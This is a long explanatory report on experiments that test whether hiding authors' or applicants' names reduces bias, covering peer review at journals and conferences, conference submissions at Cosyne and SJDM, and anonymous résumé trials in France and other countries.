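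Stelmakh and colleagues propose a fix that doesn't need a quality score. All reviewers bid on papers without seeing the authors' names, the software assigns each paper to two reviewers, and one of the two is then chosen at random to see the names. The test uses only the pairs who disagree about whether to accept the paper. If names don't matter, the reviewer who sees them should be the one who favors acceptance in about half of these pairs, whether the authors are famous or unknown.

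They say they are neither proving nor disproving the bias at the 2017 conference, and some of the trial's results don't depend on the disputed test. The drop in the number of bids is a simple comparison between two randomly formed groups, so it still holds. The tilt of bids towards top institutions is also fairly reliable. It was adjusted for how attractive each paper was, but the adjustment uses bids from 121 blind reviewers instead of scores from two. The result for scores is much less reliable, because it could reflect bias, better papers from top groups, or both.

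Some outside evidence supports the bias explanation. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers saw authors' names. But conferences choose their own policies and may differ in other ways that affect newcomers. The organisers of the web search conference were convinced enough to switch to double-blind review in 2018.

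### One manuscript under three names

Giving every reviewer the same paper makes it possible to see the effect of the author's name without measuring the paper's quality. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this with a finance journal in *Nobel and novice*. The paper was by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher who had 42. Both worked at Chapman University and also co-wrote the study. The journal's editor sent out about 3,300 invitations to review the paper. Each reviewer saw only Smith named as the corresponding author, only Inoua, or no author. The paper was not online, so reviewers could not look it up.

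The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers who accepted an invitation without names and saw a name, if any, only on the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

Compared with hiding the name, showing Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points, and showing Inoua's raised it by about 17. All these differences are statistically significant. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave better answers to all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Referees can check the tables by looking at them, so the better marks there seem to reflect a good impression created by the name more than a careful inference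 from Smith's record. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect in psychology, where a good first impression raises ratings of everything else.

Some of the 26-point shift could still be reasonable, because Smith did help to write the paper and his record is evidence about its quality. The study has no independent measure of that quality, so it can't show how much of the shift was deserved. The 17-point penalty is harder to defend, because a Nobel laureate had co-written the paper that reviewers marked down for not having heard of Inoua.

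The 65% figure probably overstates what an unknown author would face at a normal journal, where the invitation usually includes the name. When Huber and colleagues varied the invitation, 38.5% of the people who replied agreed to review if it named Smith, 30.7% if it named nobody, and 28.5% if it named Inoua. Those who agreed after seeing Inoua's name judged the paper less harshly than those who agreed without seeing any name. Among reviewers who had seen the name in the invitation, Inoua's disadvantage relative to an anonymous paper was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage was still large.

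The study used one paper with an extreme pair of authors, so its results are precise only for that manuscript. Nearly half of the blind reviewers wanted to reject it, which suggests that it was the sort of paper where a name could sway the decision. An earlier trial by Kanu Okike and colleagues at an orthopaedics journal had a similar result. Reviewers were more favourable to a fabricated paper when they saw it credited to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons than when the names were hidden. That trial also used a single paper and very eminent names.

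### Country, language and sex

The ecology journal Functional Ecology ran a trial on many papers by ordinary authors. Fox (2019), then the journal's executive editor, explained in *Single vs double-blind peer review* that researchers feared bias over gender, nationality, location and reputation, and that nobody knew whether it affected this journal. All authors had to submit anonymised papers. The journal then picked half of the submissions at random and added a title page with the authors' details. Because of this random split, the two halves should have been about equally good, and the comparison did not need a quality score.

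The trial ran from 2019 to 2022. It covered 3,739 submissions, of which 1,432 went out for review (*Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial*, 2023).

As in Blank's experiment, papers without names got lower ratings on average, and editors were less likely to invite the authors to revise them, according to *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions*. The drop was confined to papers whose first authors lived in richer countries, or in countries where more people speak English well. These papers did much better than the rest when reviewers saw names, but about equally well when they didn't. Fox (2023), in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*, adds that authors from less wealthy countries got similar reviews either way. So reviewers were favouring one group, with no sign that they were marking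 the other down.

Accurate statistical discrimination is an unlikely explanation, because blind reviewers rated papers from richer countries about the same as the others. If those papers had really been better, blind reviewers should have noticed at least some of the difference. This argument applies only to papers that editors sent out for review, and it assumes that blind reviewers could recognise quality. Many of them guessed who the authors were, which would normally make the effect of hiding names look smaller than it is.

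Hiding authors' names can help authors from poorer countries even though their scores didn't rise. If a journal has a limited number of pages, an undeserved point for one author can keep another author from being published.

*The present and future of peer review* describes similar evidence from medical research, where a comparison of conference abstracts found that reviewers favoured authors from prestigious American institutions and from English-speaking countries when they could see names. Tomkins and colleagues note that Blank's experiment found the opposite for foreign authors, who did better when reviewers knew who they were. Blank studied an American economics journal in the 1980s, and the advantage of being known to referees may differ between fields and periods.

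At Functional Ecology, more people agreed to review papers when the authors' names were hidden, although editors had worried that fewer would. This shortened the average time to a decision by about 3.5 days. Papers by laureates may be an exception, because a laureate's name could attract reviewers.

The trials give less support to the worry that reviewers are biased against women. At Functional Ecology, women's papers did as well as men's or slightly better, with or without names. The odds multiplier of 0.78 at the web search conference was not statistically significant, but when Tomkins and colleagues pooled it with results from six other experiments, the combined disadvantage for women was. Comparisons of a journal before and after a policy change provide much weaker evidence. At Behavioral Ecology, women's share of first authors rose by 7.9% after the journal began hiding names, but a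 second team analysed the same data and found that the rise was not unusual compared with journals that had kept named review.

Largent and Snodgrass also describe a pooled analysis of experiments in which people rated the same work under a man's or a woman's name. In 73% of the experiments the ratings did not differ significantly, in 20% the man's name did better, and in 7% the woman's did. The gap was close to zero for high-quality work and larger, to the woman's disadvantage, for middling work. Blank's results for institutions show the same pattern, with names mattering least at the top and bottom.

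### How scores can change while decisions don't

In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, switched from named to double-blind review. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) analysed 5,027 papers using the reviews that ICLR publishes. The researchers divided each year's papers into thirds by how often other researchers had cited the authors. Between 2017 and 2018, average scores for the most-cited third fell significantly. Scores for the other two thirds did not change significantly, and neither did the acceptance rate of any third.

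This comparison was not randomised, and the conference may have changed in other ways between the two years. Sun and colleagues ran the same comparison on scores for 2018 and 2019, both double-blind years, and found no significant change in any group. That makes the new policy the most likely cause of the 2018 drop.

Hiding names can lower scores without changing the acceptance rate, because a decision depends only on whether the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a conference accepts every paper that averages 6 or more, and a famous name adds half a point. A famous author's paper that scores 7.5 with the name scores 7 without it and is accepted either way. One that scores 4.5 with the name scores 4 without it and is rejected either way. Hiding the name changes the decision only for papers that score between 6 and 6.5 with it. In 2017 and 2018 ICLR accepted about half of its submissions,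 by Sun and colleagues' definition of acceptance, and many papers by prominent authors scored well above the threshold. A small shift in average scores is also easier to detect than a small shift in a yes-or-no outcome, so the study may have missed a modest change in acceptances.

Names should therefore matter more to decisions when more papers fall near the acceptance line. ICLR's later reviews offer a rough test, because the conference lets authors post their papers online in advance, so reviewers can find out who wrote them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, studied over 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 and compared papers posted before the review period with papers that stayed offline until after the decisions. Scores rose with the rank of the authors' institutions in both groups, as they would if researchers at better-ranked institutions wrote better papers,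 but they rose more steeply for the papers already online.

The extra slope is small, between 0.06 and 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10 between the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked institutions. It is statistically significant when Zhao and colleagues average the ranks of all the authors or use the best-ranked author, but not when they use the first author. For papers already online, a better-ranked institution made the most difference to the chance of averaging 4.5 or more, near the borderline for acceptance at ICLR, and almost none to the chance of reaching 2 or 7. Authors decide whether to post early, so the two groups of papers may differ in quality as well as visibility.

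Authors' names may also affect decisions between papers with equal scores. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) compared ICLR papers that had received equal scores and found that less prestigious authors faced a penalty of 3.4 points where an early posting made them identifiable, and 0.2 points where it did not. If names are the cause, they influence whoever chooses between equally rated papers, and a study of reviewers' scores alone would miss the effect. The paper describes the pattern as consistent with an effect of names but does not treat it as proof.

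Sun and colleagues also found that the link between authors' prestige and acceptance weakened when ICLR cut its rating scale from ten possible scores to four in 2020. With fewer scores to choose from, a reviewer may have less room to express a slight preference for a well-known author. This was another before-and-after comparison, but a shorter scale is a possible remedy that takes no extra work and can be used even when reviewers know who wrote the paper.

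### Letting authors choose

IOP Publishing, which runs physics journals, found that about half of the manuscripts sent to its journals with compulsory anonymity still identified their authors in some way. It estimated that fully enforcing the rule would take its editors an extra 1,878 hours a year. Between November 2020 and December 2021, it introduced a less demanding policy at 49 of its 57 journals. The journals gave authors a checklist for anonymising a paper and encouraged them to use it, but let them leave their names in.

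Smirnova and colleagues analysed 156,015 submissions to all 57 journals from January 2018 to February 2022. The journals switched in different months, so the researchers could compare the change at a journal that had just switched with the change over the same period at journals that had not. This method, difference-in-differences, removes trends shared by all the journals.

Authors anonymised 22% of the papers they submitted under the new policy. Uptake was above 30% in environmental and engineering journals and below 10% in theoretical ones. First authors with more than 100 citations anonymised 19% of their papers, and their odds of doing so were 31% lower than those of first authors with no citations. Women were about 20% more likely than men to anonymise their papers. The Nature journals offered a similar choice from 2015 to 2017, and only 12% of authors used it. Uptake there differed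 more by prestige, at 4% for the most prestigious institutions, 8% for the middle group and 13% for the least prestigious.

The table gives the effect of IOP's policy in percentage points. The first two columns of figures cover all papers submitted after the switch, whether or not the authors anonymised them. The last two give the estimated effect on the anonymised papers.

| First author's citations | Positive review, all papers | Acceptance, all papers | Positive review, anonymised papers | Acceptance, anonymised papers |
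|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4 | +5.6 | +9 | +19 |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8 | −4.6 | −6.1 | −14.9 |
| Over 100 | −1.0 (not significant) | −2.2 (not significant) | −4.1 (not significant) | −8.6 (not significant) |

The estimates for anonymised papers are larger than the policy's average effect because most authors ignored the policy. They also assume that the policy affected reviews only through the papers that authors anonymised. As a check, Smirnova and colleagues tested whether the policy affected editors' initial decisions on whether to send papers for review. It should not have, because editors saw the names both before and after the switch, and the effect was not significant.

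At IOP, the policy affected decisions more than reviews, the opposite of what happened at ICLR in 2018. Smirnova and colleagues think editors follow the most negative review. When they analysed the lowest recommendation each paper received, they found effects close to those on the final decision. If one hostile referee can get a paper rejected, a policy that makes one review less negative for a few papers can change quite a few decisions while hardly changing the average review.

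Voluntary anonymity therefore helped unknown authors, but it may help them less than a compulsory rule would, since the authors who benefit most from being known can keep their names on the paper. Fox objects to optional schemes because authors in high-income countries, who gained from being named at Functional Ecology, are less likely to choose anonymity. Some unknown authors also won't choose it because they don't expect bias against them.

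When anonymity is optional, choosing it can also suggest that an author has low status. In the earlier example of two groups whose papers average 6 and 5, hiding every name raised the estimate for a lower-group author's paper by 0.28, to 5.78. If authors instead choose anonymity at the rates seen at the Nature journals, 4% in the higher group and 13% in the lower, about three-quarters of the anonymous papers come from the lower group. A reviewer who knows this estimates the same paper at 5.64, so the lower-group author gains only 0.14, half as much as under the compulsory rule. If reviewers begin to treat a missing name as a sign of low status, the better-known anonymous authors have a reason to reveal their names, which makes the sign more reliable. Smirnova and colleagues point out that if this process ran to its end, nobody would remain anonymous.

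At IOP, the most-cited authors hid their names nearly as often as everyone else, so reviewers could infer little about an author's standing from a missing name. Smirnova and colleagues suggest that many of these authors did not realise they were giving up the advantage of their reputation. IOP's policy worked partly because of that. The data end in February 2022, little more than a year after the first journal switched, so authors and reviewers had little time to learn. The British Ecological Society decided to make anonymity compulsory at all its journals, starting with Functional Ecology.

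## Two conferences that checked the quality of what was chosen

The peer-review trials above measured how reviewers and editors react to a name. Their results don't rule out the main objection to blinding, which is that names may carry accurate information about quality. If so, hiding names makes the selection more equal but worse.

Testing whether that happens requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reviewers. Tomkins and colleagues used blind scores as their measure at the web search conference, so they couldn't use them to test whether blind reviewers judge worse. The measure also has to cover rejected work. Employers never see how the people they turned down would have performed, but authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere, and other researchers can cite it. In the CEPR column *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025), which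 discusses the conference study introduced earlier, Uchida calls the lack of such a measure the main obstacle to testing the objection.

### Scores at a neuroscience conference

Uchida worked with Cosyne, an annual computational neuroscience conference with a little over 1,000 attendees, as it chose papers for its 2020 meeting. Applicants send a title, a 300-word abstract and a two-page summary, and reviewers give each submission one score from 1 to 10 without seeing the full paper. Uchida randomly chose which of the 245 reviewers would see authors' names, then randomly assigned each of the 657 submissions to four reviewers in its subfield, two who saw the names and two who did not. Reviewers who saw names were not shown affiliations, so they had to know or guess where an author worked.

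| Applicant | Average score, named review | Average score, blind review |
|---|---|---|
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| At a top-20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| At a lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| Man | 6.04 | 5.85 |
| Woman | 5.82 | 5.76 |

As at Functional Ecology, hiding names lowered the scores of the favoured groups and hardly changed anyone else's. The student gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation in named review. Blinding cut it by more than 60%, and cut the gap between institutions by about 30%. The gender estimates are too noisy to show an effect either way. Uchida tested four traits, which made a chance finding more likely. After correcting for that, the p-value is 0.07 for students and 0.18 for institutions, so the student result is borderline and the institution result could easily be due to chance.

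Cosyne accepts the highest-scoring papers until the venue is full, and that year it accepted 61% of submissions. If it had used only the named scores, students' acceptance rate would have been 12 percentage points below other applicants'. With only the blind scores, the gap would have been 1 point. The gap between institutions would have narrowed only from 18 points to 17, because blinding mostly affected papers that scored well above the cutoff. At a conference that accepted only 30%, blinding would have reduced that gap from 17 points to about 7.

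### The same papers five years later

Five years after the review, Uchida's research assistants looked up every submission, allowing for changes of title. About 55% had appeared in a journal and 71% had at least one citation. The average was 26 citations.

Blind and named scores predicted citations equally well. A submission that ranked 10 percentiles higher by either score ranked about 2.6 percentiles higher in citations five years later. When Uchida weighted publications by the journal's prominence, the figures were 2.2 percentiles for blind scores and 1.8 for named ones, which is not a significant difference.

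Uchida also compared the papers that each kind of review would have accepted, and ruled out an average loss from blinding of more than about 5 citations per paper. A loss of 5 would be about a fifth of the average of 26 citations, though only a tenth of the standard deviation, which a few heavily cited papers raise to 54. At Cosyne's acceptance rate, blind review would replace about 30% of the papers that named review accepts, so an average loss of 5 citations across all accepted papers would mean that the replacements averaged about 17 fewer citations than the papers they displaced. The data therefore rule out a large loss of quality, but not a moderate one.

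Another of Uchida's comparisons bears more directly on whether names help. The average blind score explains about 7% of the variation in citation rank. Adding the applicant's career stage, institution and sex, and the sex of the head of the laboratory, raises this to 8%. Adding the scores of the two named reviewers instead raises it to 10%. Facts about the applicant added a little information that the blind reviewers had missed, but extra reviewers would have improved the predictions more.

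Acceptance itself might increase a paper's citations. Cosyne gave blind scores twice the weight of named ones in its decisions, so such a boost would make blind scores look more accurate than they were. Uchida compared papers just above and just below the cutoff and estimated that acceptance added 0.7 citations, but the standard error is nearly 13, so the estimate is too imprecise to be of much use. A more useful check is limited to the 417 papers for which both kinds of score would have led to the same decision. Among these, a paper with a named score 10 percentiles higher ranked 3.3 percentiles higher in citations on average, compared with 3.1 for the blind score, and chance could easily explain the difference.

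Uchida found no sign that blind reviewers put in less effort. Their comments were as long as those of named reviewers. Among the 103 reviewers who answered a question about time, blind reviewers reported spending about 45 minutes per submission and named reviewers about 47.

### Splitting the gap into its causes

By late 2024 Cosyne was reviewing all submissions blind, and Uchida ran another experiment there to find out what reviewers believe. Reviewers predicted whether each submission would be published in a journal within five years and how many citations it would have. The form gave the average (26) and median (8) citation counts for past submissions. After finishing their blind reviews, reviewers received two more submissions with the authors' names shown. For these they also rated how engaging the talk would be, how much the author would benefit from giving it, and how much the conference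 would benefit from having the authors there. Of the 328 reviewers, 223 completed this part.

Uchida then used both experiments to divide the named-review gap into the four causes described at the start of the report. The method treats the blind score as a summary of what the submission itself shows, so if two submissions have equal blind scores, any gap between their named scores must come from the names. Blind scores are noisy, and Stelmakh and colleagues raised this objection to the web search trial, but Uchida had two for each paper and could use one to correct for the error in the other.

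Among submissions with equal blind scores, a real difference in later citations and publication counts as correct inference, and the error in reviewers' predictions of that difference counts as mistaken belief. Ratings of the talk and of the benefits to author and conference represent other aims. Uchida converted all of these into points by estimating from the 2024 reviews how much each belief moved a reviewer's score. One extra step on the five-point scale for an engaging talk went with about 0.69 more points. Reviewers rated students' talks 0.31 steps lower than those of other applicants with equal blind scores, so expectations about talks account for roughly 0.2 points of the student gap.

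The table gives the parts in points out of 10. A minus sign means the part lowers the score of the group named in the column heading. The totals differ slightly from the raw gaps because only the totals compare applicants within the same subfield and adjust for the other traits.

| Part of the named-review gap | Students | Lower-ranked institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the submission itself | −0.17 | −0.54 |
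| Correct inference about quality | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Mistaken beliefs about quality | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Other aims | −0.33 | +0.25 |
| Remainder, including dislike | +0.10 | −0.49 |
| Total | −0.45 | −0.73 |

Contrary to the objection, accurate inference would have led reviewers to mark students slightly up, because students' papers were about 8 percentage points more likely to reach a journal than other applicants' papers with the same blind score. Reviewers instead expected students to get about 5 fewer citations, when the real difference was about half a citation, though these errors are not statistically significant. They marked students down mainly because of other aims, chiefly avoiding dull talks, which they expected more from students. Uchida didn't check whether students do give duller talks, so part of what the table calls other aims could be another mistaken belief.

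The result for institutions is harder to interpret. Papers from lower-ranked institutions received about 12 fewer citations than papers from the top 20, but only about 2 fewer among papers with equal blind scores. Blind reviewers had evidently picked up most of the difference from the two-page summaries, so the institution's name could add little. The estimate of 2 is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 12 fewer citations to 8 more.

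Beliefs and other aims do not explain why named reviewers favoured the top 20 institutions, so Uchida cautiously describes the unexplained part as consistent with a preference for prestigious institutions or a dislike of the others. The evidence is weak, because the institution gap between submissions with equal blind scores is only 0.19 points and may be zero. The unexplained part is bigger than the gap itself because the 2024 reviewers thought the conference would benefit more from authors at lower-ranked institutions, which should have raised those authors' scores.

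The 2024 result for institutions also went the other way, with blinding lowering the scores of applicants from lower-ranked institutions by 0.5 to 0.6 points relative to those from the top 20. The named reviews came last and only from reviewers who agreed to do them, so this comparison is less reliable than the one from 2019. But Uchida's method uses beliefs from 2024 to explain scores from 2019, so it works only if reviewers' beliefs stayed much the same in between.

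### Noise at a decision-making conference

*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at the conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, whose members study how people choose. The researchers randomly split more than 100 reviewers into two groups, one that saw who had written each submission and one that did not. Each of the 530 submissions got at least three reviews from each group. The submissions were abstracts of about 600 words, and each reviewer read about 30.

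Only 40% of the top-rated submissions in one system were also top-rated in the other. There were 108 talks, and two lists of 108 drawn at random from 530 submissions would share about 20%. Panels of reviewers disagree even when they work under the same rules, so the low overlap doesn't mean that names changed most of the choices. In Uchida's data from Cosyne, the scores of two named reviewers of the same paper correlated at 0.26, those of two blind reviewers at 0.23, and those of one of each at 0.25. If single scores correlate at about 0.25, averages of two scores should correlate at about 0.40 even when names make no difference, and Cosyne's average blind and average named scores did correlate at 0.40. Blind review would replace 30% of accepted papers, and Uchida estimates that 25 of those 30 percentage points reflect which reviewers a paper happened to get.

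In *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), a press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, Timothy Pleskac says "Our biggest surprise was the noise". He suggests conferences could pick a top group and then hold a lottery within it. A lottery would also keep names from deciding close calls.

Names affected particular groups differently here than at Cosyne. Reviewers who saw names favoured submissions with senior coauthors, but they also favoured first authors who were doctoral students or research scientists, whereas reviewers who saw names at Cosyne scored students lower than everyone else. They also rated Asian first authors lower than white ones. Male first authors scored slightly higher in both systems, with a larger advantage in blind review, but submissions with more male coauthors did worse when reviewers couldn't see the names. In the study's online supplement,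 *Single- vs. double-blind review*, the researchers report that the effects of blinding linked to sex, race and senior coauthors lose statistical significance after a correction for running many tests. They prefer a Bayesian analysis that makes no such correction. Either way, the opposite results for students make it risky to predict whom blinding will help at a third conference.

On quality, Pleskac and colleagues found much the same as Uchida. Named and blind ratings were about equally good at predicting which submissions would eventually be published in a journal, and how good the posters were among the subset that judges rated. Neither kind of rating predicted how good the talks were, how many questions they drew or how many people came, and neither did the authors' characteristics. That casts some doubt on the Cosyne reviewers' belief that students would give duller talks, though the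 evidence comes from another field. Also, only highly rated submissions became talks, which makes any relationship harder to see.

The study could also have missed a real difference in how well the two systems predict outcomes. The researchers calculated that, with 530 submissions, their least sensitive test would detect a difference of 0.17 between the systems' correlations with an outcome about 83% of the time, but a difference of 0.10 only 39% of the time. The correlations themselves are probably not much larger than that, so named review could be noticeably better or worse without the study showing it. But a large advantage for names is unlikely, since two conferences in different fields found none.

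### How far the results reach

According to the estimation formula, a name should help most when reviewers have very little to read, as they did at both conferences. Names added little even there, which suggests they would add even less for referees who read whole papers. In Huber and colleagues' trial, however, the laureate's name swayed referees who had the full manuscript.

Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, partly because researchers may cite famous authors for being famous. This would give named reviewers an advantage, since knowing who the author is would help them predict those citations. Blind scores still predicted citations as well as named ones did, so Uchida argues that blinding may even improve the selection by true quality. Papers by women had about 11 fewer citations than papers by men with the same blind score, while the 2024 reviewers expected a difference of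 about 1. Those reviewers may have missed a real difference in quality, or they may have been right and researchers under-cite women. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Both studies also come from academic conferences, which accept many submissions and lose little if one is weak. An employer filling a single post has more to lose from a weak choice. Reviewers who saw an author's name could use only what they happened to know about that person. When Cosyne's reviewers could see names, applicants with more past citations than most got no clear bonus once Uchida accounted for career stage and institution. Neither conference tested what reviewers would do with an organised record of how each author's earlier work had turned out.

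## Job applications without names

At the two conferences, reviewers lost little by not seeing names, because the submissions already showed most of what reviewers could have learned from the names. A résumé, by contrast, records what has happened to a person as well as what the person can do, and a name or an address can change how a recruiter reads the rest. In the first large randomised trial of anonymous résumés in France, anonymity hurt the candidates it was meant to help.

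### The French law and the experiment

In November 2005, riots in the suburbs of Paris and other French cities drew attention to unequal chances of finding work. The following March, parliament passed an equal opportunities act that required firms with more than 50 employees to recruit from anonymous résumés. But the government never issued the regulations needed to enforce the requirement, according to *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies. In 2009 the public employment service, Pôle Emploi, launched a voluntary scheme instead, partly to find out whether the law was worth enforcing.

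*Evaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2011) describes a scheme that ran in eight French departments from November 2009 to November 2010. It covered firms with more than 50 staff that offered a job lasting over three months and had asked Pôle Emploi to screen candidates for it. An adviser told each firm that it had an even chance of getting résumés with or without names. If the firm agreed, the adviser picked a first batch of suitable candidates, and a computer then decided at random which kind of résumé the firm would see. The résumés for a vacancy either all had names or all lacked them, so within the batch a nameless candidate never competed with a named one.

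J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* reports that résumés for anonymous vacancies omitted name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children, but kept education and work history. The adviser also arranged the interviews, so the recruiter did not learn who a candidate was until they met. Firms could still take named applications through other channels, which accounted for about two-thirds of hires.

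Of the firms that advisers invited, 1,005 (62%) agreed to take part, but the advisers had been selective about which firms to invite. Between January and March 2010, they offered the scheme to fewer than half of the eligible firms, partly because they feared extra work and dissatisfied employers. Some advisers also ran the draw before choosing the candidates, so they could have chosen candidates to suit the result. Behaghel and colleagues dropped 15 vacancies for breaches of procedure in the first five months, and Pôle Emploi's head office then took over the draw and the removal of names for most vacancies.

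Another 254 firms cancelled or filled the job before the draw. That left 751 firms and 3,965 applicants, according to the trial's registry entry, Barbanchon, Behaghel and Crepon (2015), *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*. The researchers tried to survey about half of the applicants by phone, and 65% of that group (1,268 people) responded.

### What happened to the candidates

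The researchers counted candidates as minority candidates if they were born abroad, had immigrant parents, or lived in deprived neighbourhoods. The table shows the chance of an interview.

| Candidates | Names shown | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 |
| Other | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |

In percentages, the gap between the two groups grew from 2.5 points to about 12. J-PAL attributes similar estimates to the published paper, with a gap of 2.4 points when names were shown and 13 when they were hidden, an increase of 10.7 points. Rounding in the odds is enough to explain the difference between the two sets of figures. At the hiring stage, the gap widened by 3.7 points.

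J-PAL gives no margins of error, but the sample size is enough to estimate them roughly. If between a quarter and a half of the 1,268 respondents were minority candidates, and each respondent counted as independent, the standard error would be about 3.5 points for the interview result and, if firms hired around 3% of candidates, about 2 points for the hiring result. The true errors are probably larger, because candidates for the same job faced the same recruiter. The interview result is about three times its estimated standard error, so it would probably remain statistically significant after correcting for this. The hiring result is less than twice its standard error even before that correction, so the evidence that minority candidates lost jobs is weaker than the evidence that they lost interviews.

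Women did no better on average when firms could not see names. When names were visible, male recruiters favoured men and female recruiters favoured women, though the female recruiters' preference was weaker. Both preferences disappeared when the names were removed. The table shows the results for male recruiters.

| Candidates | Interview, names shown | Interview, names removed | Hired, names shown | Hired, names removed |
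|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 in 27 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 167 | 1 in 17 |
| Men | 1 in 5 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 59 |

Male recruiters who did not see names interviewed women at more than twice the rate at which they interviewed men, perhaps because the women's résumés were better or by chance. The hiring figures need particular care because only about 630 respondents were in each half of the trial. A rate of 1 in 167 therefore can't represent more than three or four hires and may represent one.

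The women's gain lasted beyond the interview, even though recruiters could see at that point who they were. Of the women male recruiters chose to interview, about one in six got the job when applications had names, compared with about one in three when they did not. This suggests that these men did not simply dislike the idea of hiring women, since they could have turned them down at the interview.

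Removing names had no visible downside for employers. Firms that received applications without names filled their vacancies as often and as fast as firms that saw names, held as many interviews, and kept the same share of recruits after the trial period. But Pôle Emploi removed the names and arranged the interviews, which firms would otherwise have had to do themselves or pay for.

### Favourable firms and lost allowances

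The gap between minority candidates' résumés and those of other candidates was 13 points when recruiters worked without names, and it nearly disappeared when they saw the names. In the firms that took part, then, showing names and addresses helped minority candidates by about ten points relative to others.

One explanation is that firms chose whether to take part, and employers who prefer not to hire the children of immigrants have little reason to join a government trial on discrimination. J-PAL reports that participating firms, when they saw names, were twice as likely to interview minority candidates as firms that declined, although the two groups looked alike in most other ways. If this explanation is right, the trial measured what happens when blinding prevents well-disposed recruiters from acting on their goodwill, and it provides little evidence about hostile recruiters.

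In 2011 Behaghel and colleagues doubted that this was the full explanation, since not all the participating firms had exemplary records. They also found no sign that firms had treated minority candidates better because researchers were watching.

J-PAL's comparison allows a rough guess at what a compulsory rule would have done. Participating firms that saw names interviewed 1 in 10 minority candidates, so the firms that declined presumably interviewed about 1 in 20. Participating firms that did not see names interviewed 1 in 22. With similar applicants and no names, the firms that declined would probably have ended up near 1 in 22 as well. Minority candidates would then have lost interviews at the more favourable participating firms without gaining any elsewhere. This suggests that compulsion alone would not have made the policy work, although the firms that declined may have had different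 vacancies and applicants.

The other explanation is that anonymity hides information that would excuse weaknesses in a résumé. A two-year gap between jobs normally counts against a candidate, but a recruiter who knows that the candidate lives in a neighbourhood with few jobs may attribute the gap to that. Without the address, the recruiter sees only the gap. The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work*, a 2011 report in an English-language newspaper in France, says the researchers also suggested that recruiters forgive faulty French when they see a foreign name.

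The formula from the start of the report shows how hiding names can penalise minority candidates who are as good as the others. Suppose both groups have an average quality of 5 and both variances are 1, but disadvantage makes each minority résumé look a point worse than it should. An average minority candidate's résumé then reads as a 4 and an average other candidate's as a 5. A recruiter who sees the names adds the missing point back and rates both candidates at 5. Without names, the recruiter can't tell whose résumé needs correcting. If the groups are equally common, the best estimates are then about 4.8 for the minority candidate and 5.2 for the other, and even a perfectly fair recruiter can't avoid this gap.

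Behaghel and colleagues tested whether hiding names stops recruiters from making allowances for minority candidates by looking at how recruiters weighed weak points on a résumé. Participating firms that saw names gave less weight to interrupted work histories and other negative signals when the candidate belonged to a minority, and such interruptions were more common among minority candidates. This pattern is consistent with recruiters making allowances when they see names. It would also appear if the firms simply wanted to interview more minority candidates and so overlooked their gaps. The test therefore does not cleanly separate the two explanations, and *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015), the published paper, relies on both.

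Recruiters were right to make these allowances if gaps in minority candidates' work histories don't predict how well they would do the job, and in that case anonymity made selection worse. The experiment provides only weak evidence on this question. The share of recruits who stayed on after their trial period did not change.

### Other trials, and the stage after the interview

Employers elsewhere have tried anonymous applications, nearly always hiding names only until the interview. The results vary.

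| Trial | Effect on who reached an interview or shortlist | Effect on job offers |
|---|---|---|
| France | Gap widened for minority candidates | Gap widened, with weaker evidence |
| Sweden | Gaps closed for women and immigrants | Gain lasted for women only |
| Netherlands | Gap closed for ethnic minorities | No change |
| Germany | Mixed, depending on the employer's earlier practice | Mixed |
| Finland | Gap closed for applicants with foreign names | Gain lasted |
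| Australia | Women and minorities lost a small advantage | Not measured |

In the Australian study, more than 2,000 public servants shortlisted invented candidates for a senior job. They were about 3% more likely to choose a woman, and 3% less likely to choose a man, when the application showed the candidate's sex. As with the French firms, blinding would have removed a preference for the group that its supporters hoped to help. In *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* (2014), Ulf Rinne, an economist who helped to evaluate the German trial, concludes that anonymous applications can reduce discrimination only where there is a lot of it. He also warns that they may just postpone discrimination until later in the process.

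Sweden is the usual example of postponed discrimination. Immigrants reached interviews more often when recruiters couldn't see their names, but they received no more job offers. Suppose that, among 100 immigrant applicants, blinding raises the number of interviews from 10 to 15 and the number of offers stays at 2. The interviewers may have rejected the extra five because they were immigrants, or the extra five may have been borderline candidates, who rarely get the job whatever their background. Counts of interviews and offers can't distinguish these explanations. American orchestras had the same problem, since most of them took the screen down for the final round.

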